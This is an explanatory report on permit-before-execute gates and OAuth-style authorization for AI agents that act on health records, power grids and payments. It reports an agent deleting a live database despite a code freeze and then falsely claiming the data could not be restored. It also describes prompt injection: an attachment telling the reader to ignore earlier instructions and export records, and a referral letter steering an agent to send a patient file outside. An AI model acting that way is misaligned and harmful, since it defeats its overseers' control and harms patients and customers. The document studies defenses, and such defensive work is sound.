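# Authorization of AI agents that act on health records, electricity grids and payment systems

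## What changes when an AI agent operates a regulated system?

In computer security, authorization means deciding whether a given requester may perform a given operation. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Some of those tools can now write to health records, propose commands to electrical equipment and make payments, in fields that have long had strict rules about who may do what. Those rules were developed for people, who can lose a license or a lawsuit, and for programs whose behavior an engineer fixed in advance. An agent is a little like both, but neither the rules for people nor the rules for programs fit it.

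One proposed remedy is a gate, a component outside the model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. The gate allows the action, denies it, or escalates it to a person for a decision. Each allowed action receives a permit, a short-lived record that covers only that exact action. Most of the technical work on such gates consists of 2026 preprints, which are papers released before peer review, so their claims deserve caution.

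### From a request to an action

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a preprint about one such gate, describes the usual path from a user's message to an action. The user sends a message to the agent runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, and the runtime forwards the conversation to the model. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, which is a structured request with a named operation and parameters. Nothing outside the conversation changes until the runtime executes that call against a file, a database or some other service.

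The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives an example of a request that calls a tool named "search" with one argument, "otters". The request also includes the protocol version and the client application's name and version, but it has no field for the person who wanted the search or their reason for it. A request to prescribe a drug could have the same structure, with a patient, a drug and a dose as its arguments.

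*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between physicians. The agents worked in a working electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a provider keeps patient data and orders. The tasks required 27 tool calls on average. In one task, an endocrinologist asks for help with a 69-year-old woman who takes hydrocortisone because her adrenal glands produce too little cortisol, and who has written in about fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, first called a tool to look up the patient by record number, then made further calls to fetch her diagnoses, current drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. After each call, the runtime added the result to the conversation, and the model produced its next output from the longer text.

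All of those calls only read data. The same tool set contains four operations that write to the record, including one that creates a medication order from a patient, a drug name, a dose and a frequency. In this run the agent mistook a secondary form of adrenal insufficiency for the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, which has no use in the secondary form and can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and cause fluid overload. The agent also wrote an urgent cardiology referral into its plan but never placed the order. A medication order for fludrocortisone would have looked normal when the program received it, because it would have named the right patient and a real drug and come from a valid account.

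Engineers separate the model's output from the decision to act on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats every tool call as a proposal. The surrounding system must establish who or what is making the request (authentication), decide whether to allow the operation (authorization), enforce that decision and keep a record. This applies to reads as well as writes, since a read can expose private data.

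The proposal can also differ greatly from what the user typed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how the agent turns a request into a goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into a concrete operation with parameters. If a physician types "adjust her steroid," the agent supplies the drug and the dose, and the patient's condition may have changed by the time the call runs.

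### A clerk, a fixed program and an agent

Hospitals, utilities and banks have always delegated work to people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that delegating to software differs because human delegates work within a system that holds them accountable. An employer can question a clerk, a court can hear the clerk as a witness, and a licensed professional can lose the license. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has designed the system to assign responsibility. Audits and sign-offs also run at the speed of human work. A clerk who has misunderstood a rule makes a few mistakes before a colleague notices, while an agent with access to ten thousand accounts can apply the same misunderstanding to all of them in an afternoon. People also say when they are unsure. Dykstra notes that language models write in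 much the same confident tone whether or not they have good grounds, so a supervisor loses a signal that colleagues learn to read in each other.

So far, the law has held whoever deployed the software liable for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case and argues that the technical record falls well short of what a court would want. Current protocols can show that an agent existed and had technical permission, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves liable, just as a human agent stays liable for personal wrongs even when an employer is liable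 too. That argument assumes that AI agents have stable goals and would respond to incentives. Today, a hospital or bank that deploys an AI agent cannot share liability with it.

Banks already run payment batches overnight, and laboratory systems file results without a human click. But a conventional program does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so testing it is a good guide to how it will behave next time. An AI agent can act differently on the same input. Liu and colleagues tested twelve models, running each task three times per model. The best, GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, completed 46% of tasks in an average run and 28% in all three. The two figures would be equal for a program that always behaved the same way. Other language models did part of the grading, which may explain some of the 18-point gap, but probably not all of it.

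Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an attachment containing a sentence that tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions and export all records. A conventional program would store that sentence as data, and a clerk would probably find it odd and ask someone. A model receives the user's request and the attachment as text in the same conversation, and it may propose the export. People outside the organization write some of what agents read, including referral letters, supplier invoices and equipment manuals.

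### Why a valid login does not show intent

When a person logs in and presses a button, the system treats the action as that person's decision. This inference is reasonable because the person at the keyboard chose the action, though it fails when someone uses a stolen password. When an AI agent operates the system, the person still logs in but the model chooses the action, so a genuine login is no longer evidence of what the person wanted.

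Zhu and Wang describe an organization that gives an agent rights to read, export, create and delete records, because different jobs need different rights. A user asks to see this period's records and a note of any anomalies. If the agent proposes a bulk export instead, it passes a credential check because it holds the export right. Similarly, if the user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50 and the agent submits 2,350, the right to create entries covers both amounts. Surapani and colleagues find similarly broad permissions in OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on an account held with another. An ordinary OAuth permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task.

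Security engineers have long called part of this problem the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without the authority to take an action induces a program with legitimate authority to take it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an incident in which the attacker had valid access and no policy governed what the system then executed. It also cites an industry study in which only 37% of organizations tied their agents' access to a stated purpose. Such studies are weak evidence for an exact figure, but the true one is probably not close to 100%.

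Common standards let whoever builds the system decide how a human approves an agent's actions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) wrote a February draft for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it could convey the intent of its actions, and how to keep its rights to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has published a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more,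 according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Zhu and Wang use "intent" to mean the request as the user stated it in a trusted message. A gate cannot observe what the user has in mind, but it can compare a proposed action with that request and with any rules that apply. How useful the comparison is depends on the system the agent is operating.

### The record, the grid and the account

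An EHR holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, notes and orders. Outside software reads and writes these records through FHIR, the standard data format and web interface for health records, which the large commercial vendors support. In FHIR, a prescription is a record of type MedicationRequest, and creating one does not directly affect the patient. A pharmacist still has to dispense the drug, and then a nurse gives it or the patient takes it. So people usually have to act on an agent's order before it can harm the patient, though they may assume that whoever placed the order had already thought about it.

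Operators in a grid control center keep voltage and frequency within safe limits from minute to minute. They work through SCADA, the supervisory systems that collect grid measurements and send commands to equipment. A command may open or close a breaker, the switch that connects a line or transformer to the network, or it may redispatch generation, which means telling some power plants to produce more and others less, often to relieve an overloaded line. Power then redistributes itself over the whole network at once, including over lines the command did not target. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, warns that instability can spread into cascading failures. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty specific to language models, which can produce plausible grid figures that violate physical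 limits, in the same format and tone as correct ones. Agents that command equipment are still mostly a prospect. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 23% of grid operators used AI of any kind in daily operations such as forecasting demand, and operators preferred to keep it in an advisory role.

A transfer instructs a bank to lower a customer's balance and credit someone else. The instruction needs little more than a payer, a payee, an amount and a reference, and an agent may send it through the bank's interface or a payment service. The bank can check whether the balance covers the amount and whether the credentials are valid, but not whether the customer wanted the goods or meant to pay this payee. Some designs therefore add a mandate, a signed statement of the purchases and payments the customer has allowed the agent to make.

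### Three actions compared

The table compares one typical action from each system. The entries describe ordinary practice, and details differ between countries and institutions.

| | Medication order | Breaker or redispatch command | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel the order until the patient receives the drug; nobody can take back a dose | Operators can often reverse the command within minutes; they cannot undo a blackout or burnt-out equipment | The bank can often stop a transfer that has not settled; after that, recovery depends on the recipient, the banks and any refund rules |
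| Time available for a check | Usually minutes to hours; far less in an emergency | Hours or days for planned work; minutes or seconds during a disturbance | Seconds for an instant payment; hours or more for a scheduled one |
| Who is harmed by an error | The patient | Customers across the network, crews working on the lines, owners of equipment | The payer, or the bank where rules shift the loss to it |
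| Who must authorize the action today | A clinician with the legal power to prescribe | The operator on duty at the responsible control center | The account holder, or someone the holder has empowered |

Medication orders are difficult to authorize mostly because they require judgment about one patient. Software can catch a dose outside the normal range or a recorded allergy, but catching the fludrocortisone error would have required a reviewer, human or otherwise, who understood which form of the disease the woman had. There is usually time for that review, and the harm it prevents may be permanent. Both are reasons to have a qualified person decide on the content of the order before the agent writes it to the record.

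A grid command from an authorized operator can still overload a line. Its safety depends on the state of the network at that moment, which a computer can estimate. Assurance therefore relies on a network twin, a computer model of the grid that predicts the effect of a command before anyone sends it. It also relies on a permit that expires once the measurements behind the prediction are out of date. Reviewers may have only minutes, so much of the checking has to be automatic.

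A payment is correct if the customer agreed to the payee and the amount. Unlike an action on health records or the grid, it involves no physiology or physics that the agent could get wrong, so the agent needs evidence of consent. If that evidence is false, a spending limit can cap the loss. Financial loss is also the only one of the three kinds of harm that someone can fully compensate afterwards, provided the rules establish who pays.

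The consequences of refusing an action also differ by system. A gate that fails closed refuses an action when the gate itself, or information it needs, is unavailable. For most transfers, the result is a late payment and an annoyed customer. But a refused drug order can leave a patient untreated, and a refused redispatch can leave a power line overloaded until protective equipment trips it, so refusals in health record and grid systems need their own safety case.

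## How does a permit-before-execute gate work?

A gate can refuse only actions that must pass through it, so the design starts by removing the model's ability to act directly. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a sequence in which the model proposes an action, a separate program decides on it, and a trusted component executes it. They had scientific research in mind, but the sequence works the same way in an accounts department. Suppose a supplier emails a company to say its bank account has changed, and a clerk asks an AI agent to update the supplier's record. This routine update is a well-known opportunity for fraud, because the next payment will go to whatever account the record contains.

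### Propose, decide, execute

The model proposes an action by choosing it from a closed list and filling in its parameters, each of which has a fixed type, such as a date or an account number. The list for this agent might include "change supplier bank details", with a supplier number and a new account number as parameters. It would not include "run a database command", and if the model produced such a command anyway, the program that reads proposals would reject it. Bhattarai and Vu respond to the objection that a closed list makes the agent less useful. They argue that a deployer can add any legitimate action to the list, and that every useful deployment constrains its agent somehow, if only by relying on the model to infer the limits from context.

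UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent had a credential that worked on the live database, and the freeze existed only in the conversation, with no program outside the model to enforce it.

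The checker that decides on a proposal contains no language model. Prompt injection could work on a checking model too, because the markers that separate instructions from attachments are text that an attacker can imitate. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that an attacker can fool any learned filter that reads the same text as the agent, with some non-zero probability. They only sketch a proof and don't estimate that probability. An ordinary program that compares one account number with another doesn't have this weakness, because no wording in the supplier's email can affect the comparison.

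UT Austin splits the decision into four checks. When an agent proposes changing a supplier's bank details, a schema check confirms that the proposal contains a supplier number and an account number in the right format. A semantic check confirms that the supplier exists. A policy check determines whether this agent may request such a change, and an approval check determines whether a person has accepted this exact change.

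A checker that doesn't use a model may still depend on information from the agent's model. If the model fills in a proposal field for "supplier confirmed by phone", a rule that requires confirmation doesn't ensure that the supplier confirmed anything. Surapani and colleagues raise this problem for rules that use attributes such as purpose or sensitivity, which the runtime often cannot supply from a trusted source. The checker needs to look up the phone confirmation in a record that the agent cannot write to.

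If the checker allows the action, a trusted adapter translates it into a real call to the supplier database. Only the adapter's side of the system holds the database password. In *aiAuthZ*, for example, the agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway substitutes the real secret after it has authorized the call. An agent that bypasses the gateway therefore has no secret to log in with. The adapter is as critical as the checker, because a faulty adapter could turn an approved action into a different one. Bhattarai and Vu want all such components to be small and free of language models, so that engineers can inspect them.

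### The authorization function

*Before the Tool Call* writes the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, including its name, parameters and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. The paper's sample passport allows charges of up to $5,000 each. Π is the policy, a set of rules for one kind of action. The sample refund policy denies a refund if it exceeds the limit, if the passport does not support the currency, or if the stated reason is not on an approved list. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate), and L is a signed log entry that records the agent, the tool, the parameters, the decision and the time.

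The function runs its checks in a fixed order. The passport must be active and list the requested capability, a policy must exist for that capability, and the agent's identity must have been verified as thoroughly as the policy requires. The function then checks the policy's rules one at a time. If any check fails, it denies the call and returns a reason code. If every check passes, it escalates the call when the passport requires approval and allows it otherwise.

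The paper claims five properties for this function. The first is determinism, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. The rules contain only comparisons and tests of whether a value is on a list, so evaluation always finishes and an auditor can repeat it. The function is deterministic only if its inputs include everything that affects the result. *From Intent to Execution Grant* is stricter and makes the time and all evidence explicit inputs, so the checker never reads a clock or calls a network service itself.

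Completeness means that every valid combination of inputs produces a decision, so the calling program never has to handle a missing one. The function fails closed, meaning it denies the action, if the passport is invalid or expired or the policy is missing.

Non-bypassability means that the tool call cannot run unless the decision is "allow". By the paper's own account, nobody can prove this from the algorithm alone. The agent runtime has to call the function before every tool call, and anyone who controls the runtime can skip this check.

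Auditability means that every decision produces a signed log entry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise requires a record whether or not the action goes ahead. But a record of the decision doesn't show what the action changed. UT Austin adds a receipt that identifies the objects that changed and the effects observed by a person or system other than the agent. An agent's own report can be false, as in the Replit case, where the agent said that nobody could restore the database.

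The specification's reference implementation does not yet include escalation, so deployers who want human approval have to build it themselves. The sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000, but version 1.0 checks each call separately, so an agent could exceed the cap by splitting a payment into smaller ones. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals. The paper's author founded the company that develops the implementation, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of its performance.

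### What the theorem guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu state the central guarantee as a theorem about a closed list of actions, A, and an authorization function, σ. If σ is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action that is outside A or that σ denies.

This guarantee follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it is still useful because it holds however capable the model is and however thoroughly an attacker has misled it. Engineers can concentrate on a small program and its connections, which they can test and perhaps formally verify, instead of having to predict the model's behavior.

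The guarantee covers only authorization. The model may still propose harmful actions, and the gate will let through any that the policy allows. For example, Bhattarai and Vu note that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content.

The objection that proponents of such a gate take most seriously is that nobody can design one well, since deciding whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe is related to problems that no algorithm can solve. They answer that the gate only has to enforce policies that people have written, and that those policies can be conservative and will sometimes block legitimate work. This seems right but incomplete, because whoever writes the policy still has the hard task of deciding which actions to allow.

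A correct policy can also fail if its restrictions are lost before they reach the system that enforces it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy restricts both what the agent may send and to whom, but the system issues a credential that reads only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that every effect the credentials and checks make possible be one the policy permits when the effect is described in the policy's own terms.

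### From an approved goal to one exact operation

When the clerk asks the agent to update the supplier's bank details, neither the request nor a plan to "read the email, find the new account and update the record" includes an account number. The number appears only in the final operation, and it is what matters in a fraud. A manager who approves the goal or the plan has not approved payment to any particular account.

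In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, the gate evaluates one fully specified action, in which every parameter that could change the effect already has a value. In the paper's example, a treasury department permits a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, to one pre-approved recipient. The agent proposes to send that recipient 7,500 USDC with a fee of at most 25. A root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires evidence that the recipient is on the approved list and that the balance is sufficient. A local policy lowers the cap to 9,000 and requires several approvals. Local policies can add restrictions but cannot remove those in the root policy. The gate denies the action if any required evidence is missing, expired, unknown or in conflict with other evidence.

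The gate then ties the permit to this exact action. It puts the action into a standard form and computes a digest, a short string that in practice changes whenever any field changes. The permit contains the digest, and the component that executes the action recomputes it and checks that the two match. If someone has replaced the recipient in the meantime, the digests differ and the permit does not authorize the changed action.

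A digest of the parameters does not protect against a change in the tool. *SchemaCaps* (2026) deals with tool updates that remain compatible with existing calls but silently widen what those calls can do. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), the gateway records a digest of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, and blocks the tool's server if the description later changes. This check can still miss changes in what a tool does. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and parameters stay the same.

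*From Intent to Execution Grant* also separates the record of a decision from the authority to act on it, which it calls an execution grant. A grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and these last three states are final. In UT Austin's sample code, an approval expires after fifteen minutes and includes a nonce, a random value that the system accepts only once. Two servers could each accept the same nonce without knowing about the other, so both have to check a single authoritative record of whether the grant has been used. *From Intent to Execution Grant* tested this in a small program with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, repeated 100 times. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time. The program kept its records in memory and handled only one kind of transfer, so the result shows that the rules can run but doesn't establish that a bank could rely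 on them.

### Checking again when the action runs

An expiry time limits how stale a permit can get, but a record can still change within fifteen minutes. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) observes that many defenses for agents implicitly assume the environment doesn't change between calls. According to *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), approval queues make the problem routine, because an action's target can change while the approved action waits for dispatch.

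*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) argues that no improvement to the policy can fix this, because the gate evaluates the action in one state of the world and the action takes effect in another. Escalation usually lengthens the delay between the two, since a reviewer may take an hour to answer. The paper proves that escalation only moves the problem to when the reviewer's answer takes effect, so the system has to check the conditions again then.

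Checking again just before the action narrows the gap, but to close it the system must combine the check, the use of the permit and the effect in one indivisible step. In a database, this can be as simple as accepting an update only if the record still has the version number that the reviewer saw. Similarly, *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that the small computers that control machinery routinely check a command against the state they hold, in the same cycle that executes it. Combining the steps is probably much harder when the relevant facts and the effect belong to different organizations.

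Retries cause another problem. If the adapter sends a payment and receives no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. Conventional systems use the same identifier for every attempt so that the receiving service can detect and ignore repeats. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is less reliable with agents because, after a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, change the parameters, split the request in two or switch to another tool, and the second attempt then looks like a new operation. The gate could address this by assigning the identifier itself and refusing related proposals until the outcome of the original is known. Revoking the permit blocks a retry but does not cancel a request that the service has already received. Zhou and Zhang would have the system keep the authorization on record and treat the purchase as possibly complete until the service confirms the outcome.

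### Where the gate can sit

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for an enforcement point, ranging from a filter next to the model to the service that owns the data. For most purposes, these can be grouped into three: the agent's own software, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the system the agent acts on.

| Position of the gate | What it can see | What it often misses | How an action can get around it |
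|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The user's request, the plan and earlier steps | The current state of the target system | Code on the same machine calls the tool without the check |
| Gateway | The tool, its parameters and the identities attached to the call | The text that led the model to make the proposal | The agent finds another network route or another credential |
| Target system | The exact operation and the current record | The user's request and the agent's task | Someone with direct administrative access makes the change |

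Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a gate close to the model has more context, but a gate close to the resource has more power to enforce. *Before the Tool Call* puts its check in the agent's software, so it has to trust the runtime. *Mandato* (2026) instead uses a gateway, and the tool servers accept connections only from that gateway, whose identity they verify cryptographically. Neither the agents nor the tool servers need modification, which matters for an organization with many old systems.

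*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a central gateway is a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck, and that it governs only the calls it can observe. For instance, it does not cover what an agent does when running its own code inside a sandbox. The added delay looks manageable. The proxy in *SchemaCaps*, which runs on the agent's side, adds about half a millisecond to each call, although checks that need a remote service or a simulation will take longer.

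*Containing the Autonomous Operator* deliberately applies overlapping rules at the gateway and the target system, because the gateway can block an action earlier and with more context, while the agent cannot bypass the check at the target system. A permit can connect the two checks. The gateway decides with knowledge of the user and the task, and the permit carries that decision to the target system, which verifies the permit against the current record. The target system must therefore be able to read permits. If an older system cannot, an adapter directly in front of it could verify them, provided that nothing else can write to the system.

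### A change of bank details, from permit to refusal

Suppose that before anyone changes a supplier's bank account, the company's policy requires a record that an employee has phoned the supplier on the number already on file, and a finance manager's approval. At 10:00 the agent proposes to change supplier 4471's account from one ending in 2210 to one ending in 8834. The proposal is well formed, the supplier exists, the agent is allowed to request such changes, and the gate finds the record of the phone call. The policy also requires a finance manager's approval, so the gate escalates the proposal.

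The manager sees the old and new account numbers, the email and the record of the call. In *Mandato*'s design, the screen would also show the clause that triggered the escalation next to the proposed action. The manager approves at 10:04. The gate checks the conditions again and issues a permit for this supplier and account number. The permit is valid until 10:19, works once, and applies only to version 17 of the supplier's record, the version the manager saw.

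If nothing else happens, the adapter presents the permit at 10:06. The database confirms that the record is still at version 17, writes the new account number, moves the record to version 18 and marks the permit as used, all in one transaction. A second attempt with the same permit would fail.

But suppose that at 10:05 the supplier's real finance director calls the purchasing department to say that someone has broken into the company's email. A colleague puts a hold on the record, which moves it to version 18. When the adapter presents the permit a minute later, the approval is genuine, the permit has not expired and the account number matches, but the database refuses the change because the manager approved it for an earlier version of the record. The gate does not extend that approval to version 18. Following UT Austin's advice, it returns the reason for the refusal and the record's current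 state, and it may prepare a new proposal for the manager without executing it.

A check in the agent's software at 10:04 would have missed the hold, as would a gateway using a copy of the record from a few minutes earlier. The refusal depends on the database checking for the hold in the same step as the write. This check would not help if the fraudster had already changed the phone number on file. The staff member would have called the fraudster, the call record would have been genuine, and the gate would have issued a valid permit for the wrong account.

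## On whose authority does an agent act?

Before the gate in the bank-details example could escalate the proposal, it had to check that the agent was allowed to request such changes. This check requires identifying both the agent and the person it is working for. Whether the gate can identify them depends on how the agent logs in. Some agents borrow a person's login, some run under a program's account, and some have their own identity and act on behalf of a named person.

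### Three ways to log in an agent

The quickest way to give an agent access is to give it a person's password or run it on that person's computer under their account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity, describes such sharing as already common. A physician's agent can then do everything the physician can, including opening the records of patients unrelated to the task. The EHR's log records all of this under her name, so an investigator cannot tell her orders from the agent's. To cut the agent off, the hospital has to change her password or end her sessions, which also interrupts her work. NIST is particularly concerned about fields where nobody should be able to deny having taken an action, such as financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

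A service account belongs to a program. If one hospital agent serves forty physicians and a billing office through a single service account, the account needs every right that any of them might need, so a billing clerk's request runs with the right to prescribe. The log separates the agent's actions from people's, but it doesn't show who requested an action unless the agent's software records that too. The hospital can disable the account without locking out any physician, though this stops the agent for everyone. Programs often log in with an API key, a fixed secret string that they send with each call. As NIST points out, a key doesn't prove who is sending it, and keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

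An agent can have its own identifier and credentials, with each request also naming the person it is working for. The system can then limit the agent to rights that both it and the person hold. If a physician may prescribe opioids but her agent may not, the agent does not gain that right by working for her. The log shows both names, and the hospital can withdraw one agent's authority to act for one physician without interrupting anything else. NIST recommends this arrangement and thinks companies can build much of it with existing protocols. It is harder to achieve with consumers, because a bank has little control over which agent a customer chooses and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has shared a password.

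### Why a scope cannot describe one order

OAuth replaces the shared password with an access token. The user logs in to an authorization server and approves or refuses an application's request. If the user approves, the server issues a token, a string of characters that usually expires after minutes or hours. The application sends the token with every call, and the system that holds the data checks it. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A token also carries scopes, short labels such as "email" or "phone" that specify what the application may do.

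Suppose a physician tells her agent at 14:10 to raise one patient's morning hydrocortisone from 10 to 15 mg. The agent needs a token with a scope for writing medication orders. A token that lasts an hour permits this order, but it also permits the agent to order fludrocortisone for the same patient, enter 150 mg instead of 15, place the same order for the patient in the next bed, and place two hundred more orders before 15:10. SMART on FHIR, the health-care profile of OAuth, can narrow the scope somewhat, but a scope is a general label and can't specify a dose.

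Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, extended OAuth to solve this problem. Their example is a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, which an ordinary scope cannot specify. The extension adds a field called `authorization_details`, in which the application states exactly what it wants to do. A hospital could define its own type of request for medication orders, and the agent would then ask for this:

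```
{
  "type": "medication_order",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "patient-4471",
  "drug": "hydrocortisone",
  "dose": "15 mg",
  "frequency": "every morning"
}
```

The authorization server prompts the physician to approve these details and, if she does, attaches them to the token. The EHR must then compare the order it receives with the approved details, and an order for 150 mg fails the comparison. The authorization server must also reject requests of an unknown type or with missing or unexpected fields.

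Designers can still grant too much by accident. If one entry lists several actions and several kinds of data, Lodderstedt and colleagues treat it as a request for every combination. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos therefore has to send two entries, because a single entry would also let it change contacts and read photos.

The extension can limit authorization to a specific order for a specific patient, but it can only partly limit it to the present moment. A short expiry time restricts the token to a few minutes, but the standard doesn't make the token single-use, as a permit is.

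### Naming both the physician and the agent

Even a token with exact details may not show whether the physician or her agent is using it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. The system being called cannot tell a program that impersonates a user from the user, whereas a program with delegated authority keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative.

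To obtain a delegation token, the agent's software sends the authorization server one token that identifies the physician and another that identifies the agent. The server checks both and can issue a new token whose subject is the physician and whose "actor" is the agent. The physician's original token can also list in advance who may act for her. But the token that identifies the agent is optional. If a developer leaves it out, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token, and the EHR's log will again show only the physician.

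Revocation is a weak point because Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event and let each implementation determine whether cancelling the original token also cancels the new one. If the hospital suspends the physician at 14:15, her agent's token may keep working until 15:10. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts one minute.

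### Approval on a separate device

Users normally approve OAuth requests in a browser on the device they are using. This is awkward when the agent runs overnight. It is also risky when the agent controls the browser, because the agent could press the approval button itself.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter et al., 2021) moves the approval to a second device. The application contacts the identity provider directly, and the physician logs in and consents on, for example, her phone. A CIBA request can include `authorization_details`, so the phone could show her the patient, the drug and the dose.

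Some prompts are less informative. In an example from the software vendor Curity's documentation, *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, the message is "2X56" and the application asks for the request to expire after 90 seconds. A code like this may help the physician match the prompt to a request, but it does not describe the order. The CIBA profile of ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires a readable statement of purpose.

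### The confused deputy

Prompt injection can turn a properly authorized agent into a confused deputy. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction to forward the patient's full record to an outside address, and the physician's agent obeys. The EHR receives a valid token from an agent with the right to send records, so the authorization check passes even though the person who wrote the instruction had no authority to give it.

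Giving the agent only the authority its task requires helps here, but better authentication doesn't, since every identity in this example is genuine. If the token only allows the agent to read this letter, the agent may still propose sending the record, but the EHR will block it. This works less well when the task itself requires the dangerous right, as when the agent has to send the record to a specialist. The token then has to specify the recipient, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice.

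The problem can also arise without any misleading text. A hospital might connect its agent to one server for patient records and to another, run by an outside company, for searching the medical literature. If both servers accept the same token, the search company can present it to the record server and read whatever the agent can read. To prevent this, each token needs to name the server it is for (its "audience"), and every other server needs to refuse it.

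### When one agent delegates to another

The physician's agent might ask a second agent to check for drug interactions. The second agent needs read access to one patient's current drug list for a few minutes, but not the right to write orders. In general, an agent should never pass on a right it doesn't have, and it should pass on only the rights the subtask needs.

The first agent can exchange its token for a narrower one, but Jones and colleagues don't require the new token to be narrower. They suggest limited scopes and lifetimes, and leave the policy to each deployment. According to NIST, the Transaction Tokens specification, which is still in development, aims to carry authorization along a chain of agents and help ensure that it narrows at each step.

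To enforce this, the authorization server must be able to tell whether one permission is smaller than another. That is often easy with scopes for reading and writing. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for detailed requests, because the meaning of each field depends on the system. Permission to pay a merchant 100 euros probably includes permission to pay 50, but permission to order 15 mg of hydrocortisone should not include permission to order 5 mg, which could leave the patient dangerously short of cortisol.

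Delegated limits can also add up. An agent that may spend 5,000 euros could give three other agents a limit of 5,000 euros each. None has a higher limit than the first agent, but together they can spend 15,000 euros unless the system keeps a shared total.

A token can list the whole chain of agents that led to a request. Under the token exchange standard, however, the receiving system may consider only the current agent and the token's main fields when deciding whether to allow the request. Earlier agents are listed for information only. An EHR that follows the standard therefore cannot reject an order on the grounds that it passed through an earlier agent the hospital distrusts. The authorization server would have to refuse the token exchange before the order reached the EHR.

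### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* section (version of July 28, 2026) applies OAuth to connections between agents and tools. Authorization is optional under the protocol, but implementations that support it over the web should follow the OAuth rules. Those that communicate with a program on the same machine should take credentials from the local environment, which may be the long-lived keys NIST warns about.

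If a client calls a protected server without a token, the server refuses the call and returns the location of its authorization server. It should also list the scopes the client needs. The user approves the request in a browser, and the client receives a token that it must send with every later call. The client must name the target server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. A server must not pass on the client's token, so a record server that needs data from a separate laboratory system must use a different token there. These rules address the literature-search problem, but not the referral letter, because there the agent presents the right token to the right server.

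Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists six refinements in this version of the Model Context Protocol, none of which is a new authorization concept. For example, a client may no longer reuse its credentials with a different authorization server. Under another refinement, when an agent needs more rights partway through a task, the server lists the missing scopes, and the client should request them together with all the scopes it requested before. This keeps a long task running, but the agent's token tends to accumulate rights, even though clients should also request only what they need under the protocol.

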